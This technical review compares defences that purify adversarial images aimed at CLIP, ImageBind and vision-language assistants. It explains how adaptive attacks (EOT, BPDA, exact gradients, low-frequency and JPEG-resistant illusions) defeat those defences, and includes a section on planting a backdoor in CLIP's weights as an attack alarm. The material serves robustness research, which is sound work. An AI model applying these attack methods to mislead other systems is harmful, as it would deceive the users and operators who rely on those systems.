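| affine | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| colour jitter | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| flip | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| perspective | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

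The attack turned the image's embedding about 84 degrees away from that of the original photograph. Passing the attacked image through the VAE reduced the angle to 35 degrees. The VAE turns the embedding of an unaltered image by 22 degrees, so much of the remaining error may come from the VAE itself.

The paper doesn't report the cosine with the correct text, but it can be estimated from these numbers. The purified embedding is 0.82 times the original embedding plus a perpendicular component. If that component is unrelated to the true label, the cosine with the label is about 0.82 × 0.29, or 0.24. This is well above the 0.12 for the attacker's text, so ImageBind's zero-shot classifier would probably rank the true label above the attacker's. A third label might still rank highest, and the perpendicular component may be related to the text. Akbarian and colleagues could have settled this by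 reporting ImageBind's own zero-shot accuracy on the purified images.

The supplement presents the low cosine similarity between an attacked image and its purified version, 0.15 for the VAE, as a sign that the purifier has disrupted the attack. This is weak evidence, because an embedding unrelated to either image would also score low, and blur has the lowest value. Similarity to the unaltered original is more informative. The VAE is best by that measure, but it leads JPEG and the affine transformation by only 0.04, and with a single copy it did worse than both on the regenerated images.

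It is also unclear how the cosines "with vote" were computed, because a vote picks the most frequent label and ten embeddings have no most frequent value. Akbarian and colleagues may have averaged the ten cosines or measured only one copy.

### One encoder and probably 100 photographs

Akbarian and colleagues do not state the number of images or the perturbation budget. The matching baselines suggest that they used the 100 ImageNet photographs that Zhang and colleagues had attacked at 16/255. Every accuracy is also a whole percentage, as it would be with 100 images.

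Other figures match less closely. The illusions had an average cosine of 0.72 with the attacker's text, compared with 0.96 in the original white-box attack at 16/255. That attack ran for 7,500 steps, and a 200-step version reached 0.77. Flipping unaltered photographs gave a cosine of 0.90 in one paper and 0.97 in the other. A flip has no random element, so the photographs, or the way the two groups prepared them, must have differed.

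With 100 images, an accuracy of 43% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The VAE's 21-point gain from voting is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Its 11-point lead over the affine transformation is less certain, because the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if we treat the two results as separate samples. Both methods probably processed the same photographs, so comparing them image by image could narrow the margin.

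The larger limitation is that all of these tests used ImageBind. Akbarian and colleagues call the defence model-agnostic, which is true in the sense that a purifier placed in front of an encoder needs no access to the encoder's weights. However, they did not test whether it protects other encoders equally well. The results cover one large vision transformer, one attack method and one kind of photograph.

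### Answers that cannot be counted

Akbarian and colleagues also call their defence task-agnostic. The purifier is, because it outputs an ordinary image that any program can use, but the vote needs answers that can match exactly. It suits classification, and it could suit search if the vote decides which item ranks first. Two captions with the same meaning will rarely match word for word, and two generated pictures will almost never match pixel for pixel.

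The 43% comes from a vote that chooses one label for ten regenerated images, but the vote doesn't produce a better picture. Someone using an image generator on an attacked image would receive one of the ten, and with the VAE a single regenerated image showed the right thing only 22% of the time. The user would therefore get this lower accuracy unless the system used the winning label to select among the pictures.

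In a second experiment, Akbarian and colleagues generated a text description of each purified image. They used a separate sentence encoder to compare the description with the true label and with the attacker's. Descriptions of unaltered images stayed close to the true label, and those of attacked images were slightly but consistently further from it. Similarity to the attacker's label remained low. The diffusion model gave somewhat steadier results than the VAE. Akbarian and colleagues show these results only as a graph and don't name the model that generated the descriptions.

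Increasing the number of copies did not significantly change the text results, although it had nearly doubled the VAE's accuracy on labels. Akbarian and colleagues conclude that one copy per image is enough for this task. They pooled only the final answers. One remedy would be to give the downstream model the average of the ten embeddings, which would work for any task that accepts an embedding.

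## Standard benchmark tests on CLIP and vision-language models

Akbarian and colleagues tested their defence on a single encoder and probably only 100 photographs. Other groups have run larger tests on CLIP and on chat assistants that use CLIP's encoder to process images. Most of the attacks in these tests are untargeted, unlike the illusions Akbarian and colleagues used. Two of the defences tested, DiffCAP and MANI-Pure, rebuild the image with a diffusion model. Four others use CLIP's encoder to work out a correction.

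### DiffCAP: adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffPure uses one noise level for every image. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, set it separately for each image. Their method, DiffCAP, has four steps:

1. Compute the image's embedding with CLIP.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise and compute the embedding again.
3. If the cosine between the last two embeddings is at least 0.96 (an angle of 16 degrees), stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.
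4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model and pass the result to the classifier or assistant.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold of 0.96 using 100 photographs and their attacked versions. They added noise to both groups until the embeddings of the attacked images changed as little from step to step as those of the originals, then took the average cosine similarity at that point. DiffCAP therefore needs some examples of attacks, although the threshold hardly changed when they used other photographs.

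DiffCAP also proves that adding enough noise restores the correct label. The proof solves Cohen and colleagues' certified radius for the noise level. If a classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies of the clean image, the guarantee against an attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 requires noise with $\sigma=6.09/2.33$, or about 2.6. DiffPure's usual setting, $t^*=0.075$, corresponds to a $\sigma$ of at most 0.26, and DiffCAP typically stops earlier than that. The theorem also applies to the noisy image before the diffusion model has changed it. The evidence that DiffCAP works therefore comes from its experiments.

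In the main experiments, the attacker could compute gradients through the whole assistant but did not know about the purifier. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It used the correct captions or answers to find the most harmful direction. The table gives results for LLaVA on 500 images per task. The caption columns give CIDEr scores on COCO, a standard set of photographs. TextVQA is a set of questions about text that appears in photographs. FARE is a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on attacked images, and JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

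| Defence | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP restored the captions almost completely. It did less well on TextVQA, where it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly nine percentage points, probably because the diffusion model redraws small lettering badly. DiffPure, which adds more noise, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

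DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure seems to come partly from choosing the noise level for each image and partly from using less noise. In a further test with LLaVA and COCO, DiffPure trailed by 11 to 12 CIDEr points at its usual noise level. When Fu and colleagues reduced the level to 0.020 for every image, DiffPure trailed by only 5 to 6 points at attack budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

For attack budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also had to add a minimum noise level of 0.04 to the stopping rule. A real defender wouldn't know the attacker's budget, and so wouldn't know when to apply the minimum. With this minimum, LLaVA's caption score at 16/255 was 109.7, compared with 100.0 under DiffPure and 5.0 under JPEG-DL.

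Results were similar for an existing targeted attack, which used a CLIP surrogate to make the assistant MiniGPT-4 describe photographs with a caption of the attacker's choice. The attack raised the average similarity between the assistant's answers and that caption from 0.42 to 0.73, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.47. This attack was also not adapted to the defence.

On plain classification, DiffCAP had no clear advantage over DiffPure. On 1,000 photographs of objects from Caltech101, DiffCAP had a clean accuracy of 82.6% and a robust accuracy at 4/255 of 80.9%, while DiffPure reached 83.6% and 83.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, DiffCAP reached 87.2% and 81.1%, and DiffPure 81.0% and 79.7%. Captioning an image or answering a question about lettering requires more detail than assigning a label, which may explain why DiffCAP, the gentler purifier,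 gains most on those tasks.

### MANI-Pure: noise that depends on frequency

An image is a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the frame (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that common attacks put most of their perturbation into the high frequencies, where photographs have little content. They wanted a purifier that adds more noise at those frequencies and disturbs the rest of the image less.

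Their method splits the frequencies of the received image into eight bands and computes the average strength $M_i$ of each. Band $i$ then gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma}+\epsilon_0},$$

so weak bands count for more. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much more, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map with one number per pixel value, and the method multiplies ordinary Gaussian noise by this map before adding it to the image.

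The denoising half uses an earlier technique called FreqPure. At every step, FreqPure restores the low-frequency amplitudes of the received image and keeps the low-frequency phases close to those in that image. This preserves large shapes while the diffusion model redraws the fine detail.

Multiplying noise by a map varies its strength across the image but doesn't make it finer-grained. If the noise at each pixel is independent of its neighbours, its expected power is the same at every frequency, even when its strength varies between pixels. So the noise map, the first half of the method, may not have its intended effect. When Huang, Wu and colleagues tested the two halves separately on CIFAR-10, the noise map raised robust accuracy from 85.6% to 86.3%, while FreqPure raised it to 90.2%. Together they reached 91.0%.

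FreqPure copies low frequencies from the attacked image, so an attacker could try to hide the perturbation in those frequencies, as in the low-frequency attacks that Wesego and Rooshenas mention.

The tests used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, 512 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. The PGD attack ran for ten steps and averaged its gradients over ten random runs of the defence. BPDA, another attack method, computes the gradient using a simpler approximation of a step that is hard to differentiate.

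| Images and budget | Clean, no defence | Clean, MANI-Pure | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.9% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Huang, Wu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but the scores suggest that the gradients may not have fully accounted for the purifier. In the same CIFAR-10 test, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about one point, from 86.5% to 85.4%. In Nie and colleagues' own test, with the same kind of photographs and the same budget, it lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 18 points. The classifiers differed, but that hardly explains such a large gap. AutoAttack also lowered MANI-Pure's accuracy less than ten steps of PGD did, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. Until someone repeats the test with gradients through every denoising step, these scores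 are best treated as close to fixed-attack results.

### Counterattacks with the encoder's own gradients

A diffusion model is a large extra network, and some defences avoid it by using gradients from CLIP itself. Test-time counterattack, or TTC, which Xing and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs PGD on the defender's side. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, write its aim as

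$$\delta_{\text{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_c}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2,$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $x$ the received image and $\varepsilon_c$ the defender's own perturbation budget. TTC first adds slight random noise and measures how much the embedding moves. Depending on the result, it either leaves the image alone or looks for the small change that takes the embedding as far as possible from its present position. CLIP then classifies the changed image.

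The idea is that an attack has moved the embedding into a bad region, so almost anywhere else is better. But the formula contains nothing about the correct meaning. Su and Balogh (2025) object in *ATAC* that a counterattack can move the embedding out of the bad region without moving it towards the right answer.

TTC works much better against weak attacks than strong ones. On Caltech101, Kim and Um measured a robust accuracy of 78.8% against a fixed attack of one PGD step at 1/255 and 26.3% against a fixed attack of 100 steps at 4/255.

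Kim and Um blame TTC's use of a single, badly corrupted image and its all-or-nothing decision. Their replacement, the multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), works on two versions of the image: the original and a copy with a slight random rotation, shift and change of scale, sometimes with blur, noise or a change of colour as well. It runs four counterattack steps on each, with a budget of 8/255. It then alters each version once more at random and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If $d$ is that distance, the counterattack goes ahead at a strength of

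$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}}.$$

The strength rises from 12% at $d=0.68$ to 88% at $d=0.72$, so this "soft" weighting is still close to an on-off switch. Finally, MAC averages each label's cosine over the two versions and picks the label with the highest average.

The main test used CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and ten image datasets. The attack was 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, with gradients from undefended CLIP. MAC averaged 45.2% robust accuracy, against 6.8% for TTC and zero without a defence. Its clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as CLIP's 58.9%. On ImageNet, MAC reached 47.6% robust and 61.7% clean accuracy.

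AutoAttack gave nearly the same result as PGD (47.4%), but DI²-FGSM cut MAC's robust accuracy to 21.3%. DI²-FGSM requires no knowledge of MAC. It randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack, so the perturbation it finds tends to survive small transformations. This removes some of the advantage of MAC and similar defences, which rely on transformations to weaken the perturbation.

### A backdoor as an alarm

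A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network that makes a certain trigger in the input produce an output chosen by whoever planted the rule. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plant one for the defender, so that an attack produces a measurable signal inside CLIP.

They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions and computed how the attack changes the activations in one layer of the encoder on average. From this change they kept only directions along which unaltered photographs hardly vary, which gives a trigger direction $t$. For the signal they chose a direction $y$ from a text such as "a white teapot", again limited to directions that ordinary images barely use. Then they edited the layer's weight matrix $W$:

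$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $t$ gives $Wt+y$, so any activation along $t$ adds a proportional amount of $y$ to the output. The edit needs no training. If the signal from an image exceeds 1.93, the defence treats the image as attacked and changes it in three small steps. Two steps move the embedding away from its current position, much as TTC does. The third moves the layer's activations towards their normal range for unaltered images.

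This isn't a purifier in the strict sense, because it changes the encoder, if only in one layer.

On 16 image datasets with the ViT-B/16 encoder, the defence raised average robust accuracy from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. The attack was ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255, computed on the model without accounting for the alarm that triggers the defence. Wang and colleagues had also built that alarm using PGD with the same budget and number of steps, so the main test favours the defence.

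The first two steps account for most of the repair. Without them, average robust accuracy was 22.3%. The backdoor spares unaltered images, which probably explains why clean accuracy is six points higher than TTC's 55.0% in the same test.

With perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On six sets of general photographs, it was 57.2% under PGD and 35.3% under AutoAttack. On sets whose classes closely resemble each other, such as pet breeds and car models, it was 43.1% under PGD and 17.4% under AutoAttack. A competing method, R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts for each image, reached 42.8% on those sets under AutoAttack.

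The defence improved captions only slightly. Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA on 100 COCO photographs with two recent methods at a budget of 16/255 and scored the captions on a scale from 0 to 100. The defence raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 against one method and from 19.1 to 23.6 against the other. DiffCAP restored most of LLaVA's caption quality at the same budget, but against a different attack, so we can't tell from these results which defence is better.

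### ATAC: working back from altered copies

ATAC, by Su and Balogh, corrects the embedding without changing the image. It makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and encodes them. With $f_x$ for the embedding of the received image and $f_i$ for that of copy $i$, it computes the shifts and their average:

$$d_i=f_i-f_x,\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i .$$

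If the five shifts point in nearly the same direction (an average cosine with $\bar d$ above 0.85), the method treats the input as an attack and replaces the embedding with $f_x+7\bar d$. Otherwise it keeps $f_x$. Su and Balogh write the difference reversed, as $f_x-f_i$, which would push the embedding away from the copies, so the version here follows their description of the method instead.

The reasoning is that mirroring or rotating an attacked image weakens the perturbation, so all the copies move back towards the original meaning. A clean image has no perturbation to weaken, and its copies move in different directions.

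The factor of seven has a curious effect. Suppose the attack moved the embedding from $c$ to $c+p$, and the copies lose a share $r$ of that shift. The corrected embedding is then

$$c+p-7rp=c+(1-7r)\,p.$$

If the copies lose a seventh of the shift, the correction cancels the attack exactly. If they lose half, the result is $c-2.5p$, which is well past the original position, on the side opposite the attack. An untargeted attack moves the embedding away from the true label, so this overshoot brings it closer to the true label than the unaltered photograph's embedding was.

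This would explain why ATAC, oddly, classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Over 13 image datasets, with ViT-B/32 and ten steps of PGD at 4/255, its average accuracy was 80.9% on attacked images and 60.2% on the same images before the attack. Undefended CLIP reached 62.6% on the clean images.

Su and Balogh suspected that the attack was revealing the true label, because it uses that label to choose its direction. They tested this on six image datasets by changing the attack.

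| Attack | ATAC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| the same with a budget of 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.1% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding away from its original position | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

Accuracy went up at a budget of 127.5/255, even though that is half of the full brightness range and should ruin the picture. Stopping the attack early lowered accuracy by about a third, and the two attacks that did not use the true label lowered it by more than half. None of the attackers knew about ATAC, so these are still fixed attacks. The 35.4% figure is more relevant to adversarial illusions, which are targeted, but it comes from an attack on labels rather than one that maximises cosine similarity with a text embedding.

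### Altered views and generated copies

MAC and ATAC pool altered views, which are versions of the received image after simple operations such as rotation or blur. Akbarian and colleagues' vote pools generated copies, which a generative model has redrawn. Suppose version $i$ has the embedding

$$f_i=c+b+n_i,$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the unaltered photograph, $b$ is the error that all versions share and $n_i$ is the error peculiar to version $i$. Averaging many versions shrinks the $n_i$ but leaves $b$ as it was.

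In altered views, $b$ is mainly the part of the perturbation that remains. Rotating an image also rotates the perturbation, so much of its effect may remain in every view. A generative model replaces the fine detail, which should remove more of the perturbation. But it can make the same mistake in every copy, such as smudged lettering, and that mistake becomes part of $b$.

Averaging altered views does little on its own against a strong attack. Su and Balogh tested test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), an older method that pools CLIP's predictions over nine mirrored and cropped views. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 averaged 8.6% over the 13 datasets, with 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 32.6% on STL-10, which also has ten classes. Kim and Um also found that combining views without a counterattack hardly helped. MAC is therefore designed to reduce the shared error in each view before averaging, and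 ATAC estimates that error from the difference between the received image and its views.

Altered views and generated copies also get their variety from different sources. A designer chooses the operations that produce altered views and can make sure the views differ, but must know which operations preserve an image's meaning. Kim and Um warn that the operations suitable for medical or satellite images differ from those for everyday photographs. Generated copies vary only through the model's random numbers, which may have produced very little variation for the VAE on ImageBind.

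DiffCAP and MANI-Pure each produce a single purified image and do no pooling. A direct comparison would give CLIP ten altered views and ten generated copies of the same attacked images and pool both sets in the same way, but none of these papers includes one.

### Scores sorted by attack

The table lists classification results by attack budget, then roughly by how thorough the attack was. TTC appears three times because three groups tested it.

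| Attack | Defence | Encoder and images | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255, PGD, 10 steps | backdoor probe | ViT-B/16, 16 sets | 63.6% | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| 1/255, PGD, 10 steps | TTC | ViT-B/16, 16 sets | 63.6% | 55.0% | 24.5% |
| 4/255, PGD, 10 steps | ATAC | ViT-B/32, 13 sets | 62.6% | 60.2% | 80.9% |
| 4/255, PGD, 10 steps | TTC | ViT-B/32, 13 sets | 62.6% | 58.7% | 19.7% |
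| 4/255, PGD, 100 steps | MAC | ViT-B/32, 10 sets | 58.9% | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| 4/255, PGD, 100 steps | TTC | ViT-B/32, 10 sets | 58.9% | 56.6% | 6.8% |
| 4/255, APGD, 100 steps | DiffCAP | ViT-B/32, Caltech101 | 83.3% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| 4/255, AutoAttack | backdoor probe | ViT-B/16, 6 general sets | 79.4% | 76.9% | 35.3% |
| 4/255, lowest of three attacks | MANI-Pure | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 74.9% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
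| 8/255, lowest of three attacks | MANI-Pure | ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 88.7% |

TTC's three robust accuracies are 24.5%, 19.7% and 6.8%. TTC could therefore look fairly good or very poor if its score from one paper were compared with a rival's score from another. The encoders and images differ as well as the attacks. On the same six general datasets at 1/255, Wang and colleagues measured 43.5% for TTC with ViT-B/32, while their results for ViT-B/16 average about 32%.

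All of these attacks reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to about 1% or less, so that accuracy doesn't show which attack is harder to defend against. More steps or a larger budget can't lower it much further, but they may still make the perturbation much harder to remove. Easier datasets also inflate some scores. MANI-Pure's 88.7% comes from a ten-class dataset on which CLIP scores 94.7% before any attack, while some of the datasets behind MAC's 45.2% have a hundred or more classes.

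Which attack is stronger depends on the defence. On ImageNet at 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that TTC kept 2.7% accuracy against untargeted PGD and 25.4% against targeted PGD. ATAC showed the opposite pattern on its six datasets, with 81.4% accuracy against untargeted attacks and 35.4% against targeted ones. ATAC would lead TTC by a wide margin in an untargeted test, but the gap might be much smaller in a targeted one.

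The results for ATAC and MAC come closest to a fair comparison between papers, since both cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Caltech256 and Country211 with ViT-B/32 and ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Robust accuracy averages 86.6% for ATAC, 36.8% for MAC and 23.9% for TTC. However, ATAC can infer the correct class from the perturbation this attack produces. Against targeted PGD, its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.3% to 18.0% on CIFAR-100. Kim and Um report no targeted results for MAC.

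## Tests against attackers who know the purifier

ATAC's 80.9% and MAC's 45.2% were measured against attackers who ignored the defence. Most purifiers do much worse once the attacker takes them into account. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 70.6% to 46.8% when other researchers attacked it with better gradients. A few newer purifiers still score above 85% in adaptive tests, but their own inventors ran those tests. The reliability of such a score depends mostly on how the testers computed the attacker's gradients.

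### Building an adaptive attack

For a classifier $f$, a purifier $P$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, Wesego and Rooshenas write the adaptive attacker's aim as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\left(f(P(x+\delta)),\,y\right).$$

An attacker who wants an illusion would instead raise the cosine between the purified image's embedding and that of the target text. Either way, PGD needs the gradient of the whole chain, which depends on how the classifier's output changes with each pixel of the purified image and how each of those pixels changes with the pixels of the attacked image.

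In the images made of only "shape" and "texture", the denoiser keeps 92% of a change in shape and 0.1% of a change in texture. Suppose the classifier's score moves by 1 for each unit of shape and by 10 for each unit of texture, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. A fixed attack uses nearly all of the budget on texture, which the denoiser removes, so the score moves by 0.01. An adaptive attack uses nearly all of it on shape and moves the score by 0.09. The purifier still helps, because the same budget would move an undefended classifier's score by 1.0. But a tester who ran only the fixed attack would underestimate the damage from an adaptive attack by a factor of nine.

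Random purifiers add a difficulty, because their gradient changes from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, handles this by averaging the gradient over $K$ runs with different random draws $\epsilon_k$:

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}\left(f(P(x+\delta,\epsilon_k)),\,y\right).$$

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In an invented example, raising one pixel value increases the loss by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time, and an average over 20 runs gives it 81% of the time.

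Some steps, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. A tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real step to compute the output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Because a purified image looks much like its input, the simplest substitute for a whole purifier is a function that returns its input unchanged. This saves a lot of memory, since the attacker doesn't need to store any denoising steps. However, the gradient then contains no information about what the purifier removes, so in the example above the attacker would go back to changing texture.

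Purifiers that run an optimisation of their own on each image invite a further mistake. Each inner step changes the current image $z$ to lower the purifier's own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}(z_t),\qquad \frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}(z_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix. The correct gradient needs the second derivatives on the right. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, leaves them out unless the programmer asks for them. The code still runs, but the attacker gets the gradient of a purifier that passes every change on intact. EOT doesn't repair this, since an average of wrong gradients is still wrong. (When Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this mistake in a test of one defence, CLIPure, its robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to zero.)

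### Signs that the gradients are useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest gradient obfuscation:

- An attack with a single step succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can only send queries does better than one with full access to the model.
- An attack without any budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
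- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

None of these can happen if the stronger attack is working properly. An attacker with full access could ignore the weights and send queries, and one with a larger perturbation budget could leave part of it unused. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the image with a different one.

ATAC's fixed-attack scores show the last sign. Su and Balogh tested it on six datasets with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations that cause confident mistakes. ATAC's accuracy rose from 55.3% at 1/255 to 78.6% at 4/255. Its 88.7% against PGD at 127.5/255 is even stranger, because that budget lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same mid-grey square, and no classifier could then tell the photographs apart. The gradients were usable but were computed for CLIP without ATAC, so the scores overstate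 robustness just as they would if the gradients were useless.

A test can pass all five checks and still miss a better attack, so the checks can only discredit a score.

### Illusions that survive JPEG compression

JPEG compression is a simple purifier that cuts an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, most coarsely for the finest ones. The rounding blocks ordinary gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation from earlier work, added it to their attack and ran PGD for 200 steps at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label.

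| Illusions | ImageBind, no compression | ImageBind, JPEG | AudioCLIP, no compression | AudioCLIP, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 100% | 5% | 100% | 27% |
| built with JPEG in view | 72% | 88% | 98% | 94% |

JPEG stopped all but 5% of one set of perturbations against ImageBind, but others of the same size got through 88% of the time. The first result alone would have made JPEG look like a nearly complete defence.

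JPEG did make the attack harder. After compression, the new illusions had an average cosine of 0.40 with the target text in ImageBind, compared with 0.77 for ordinary illusions with no defence. But 0.40 is still higher than the cosine of a true image-text pair, which is about 0.29. These illusions would probably still mislead an image generator fairly often, since illusions from the query attack misled one 38% of the time at a cosine of 0.37.

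The JPEG-resistant illusions also held up under changes that the attackers had not prepared for. The cosine between embeddings before and after mirroring was 0.87 for the resistant illusions and 0.40 for ordinary ones. It was 0.64 and 0.21 for blur, and 0.74 and 0.26 for a small random rotation and shift. Averaged over six such changes, ordinary illusions scored 0.37 and resistant ones 0.78, close to the 0.88 of photographs that had not been attacked. A detector that looks for unstable embeddings would easily catch the ordinary illusions, but the values for resistant illusions and photographs overlap.

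This casts doubt on the comparison between the VAE and simple transformations. In that comparison, flips, blur and small shifts nearly always stopped the attacker's label, but the illusions were the ordinary, fragile kind. JPEG-resistant illusions might have survived several of those transformations, and perhaps the VAE too. Neither group reports testing this.

### DiffPure with better gradients

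Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with adaptive attacks. To save memory, they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards from the purified image. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through the denoising steps instead of using the adjoint method. When memory ran out, they used a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Its gradients only approximate those of the real purifier, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy against adjoint gradients and 46.8% against surrogate ones.

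They also retested three other defences. At the time, most papers on purification treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier that guides its denoising | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, an older purifier related to diffusion | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which uses no diffusion | 47.2% | 0.0% |

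A fifth defence, SODEF, is added to a classifier that already had 53.7% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients. With direct gradients, accuracy was only 49.3%, lower than without SODEF.

AutoAttack was also weak against random purifiers. It left DiffPure with 63.6% robust accuracy when using the surrogate gradients, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT, with gradients through the full defence if memory allows and through a surrogate process if it doesn't.

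Their results are another reason to doubt MANI-Pure's gradients. BPDA damaged MANI-Pure slightly more than PGD did, whereas attacks using proper gradients beat BPDA by almost 35 points on DiffPure.

DiffPure lost much less accuracy under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where PGD with EOT left it at 79.5%. But that budget is small. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, more than three times as much.

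All these tests used ordinary classifiers and tiny photographs, so the numbers don't carry over directly to CLIP or ImageBind. The undefended classifier would have scored close to zero at 8/255, so even 46.8% is a real gain from purification. But the tests refute the claim that DiffPure keeps most of its accuracy under attack.

### Low-frequency attacks and the vote

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) introduced an attack that makes smooth changes across the image. It limits how different the image looks to people, as estimated by a perceptual measure, instead of capping the change to each pixel. Such changes resemble the content of natural images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. Wesego and Rooshenas ran this attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure and against a purifier with a single denoising step. Both scored 0.0%. This result isn't directly comparable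 with the 46.8%, because this attack doesn't have to stay within 8/255.

Testers of random purifiers must also decide how many runs to count. Suppose an attacked image misleads the system in 20% of runs. A test with one run per image will usually record a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of misleading the system at least once. If the system instead took a vote over 20 purified copies, the vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

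As in the wolf and husky example, though, a vote makes errors more likely when one wrong label is the most likely answer. A wrong label that comes up in 60% of runs wins a vote over 20 copies about 81% of the time. An adaptive attacker who uses EOT is trying to create this situation, because EOT optimises perturbations to succeed on average over the random draws.

Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over purified copies, and report that it restored some robustness against ordinary attacks but didn't stop their low-frequency one. Tests by Wesego and Rooshenas also suggest that repeated runs may not be enough. They generally gave the defence 20 random runs, as many as the attacker used for EOT, and the version of DiffPure that scored 0.0% apparently had 20 as well.

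### An attack through the VAE on ImageBind

Akbarian and colleagues ran one adaptive test of their own defence, in which the attacker optimised through the VAE. To choose a threshold for success, they first attacked the undefended system and stopped each run as soon as the regenerated image received the target label. At that point the cosine with the target text averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They then set the threshold at 0.8, higher than about 98% of the successful attacks had needed, and allowed 3,000 steps.

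Attacks generally passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none did with it, and most of those ended below 0.19. Akbarian and colleagues conclude that the defence prevents illusions even when the attack includes the VAE.

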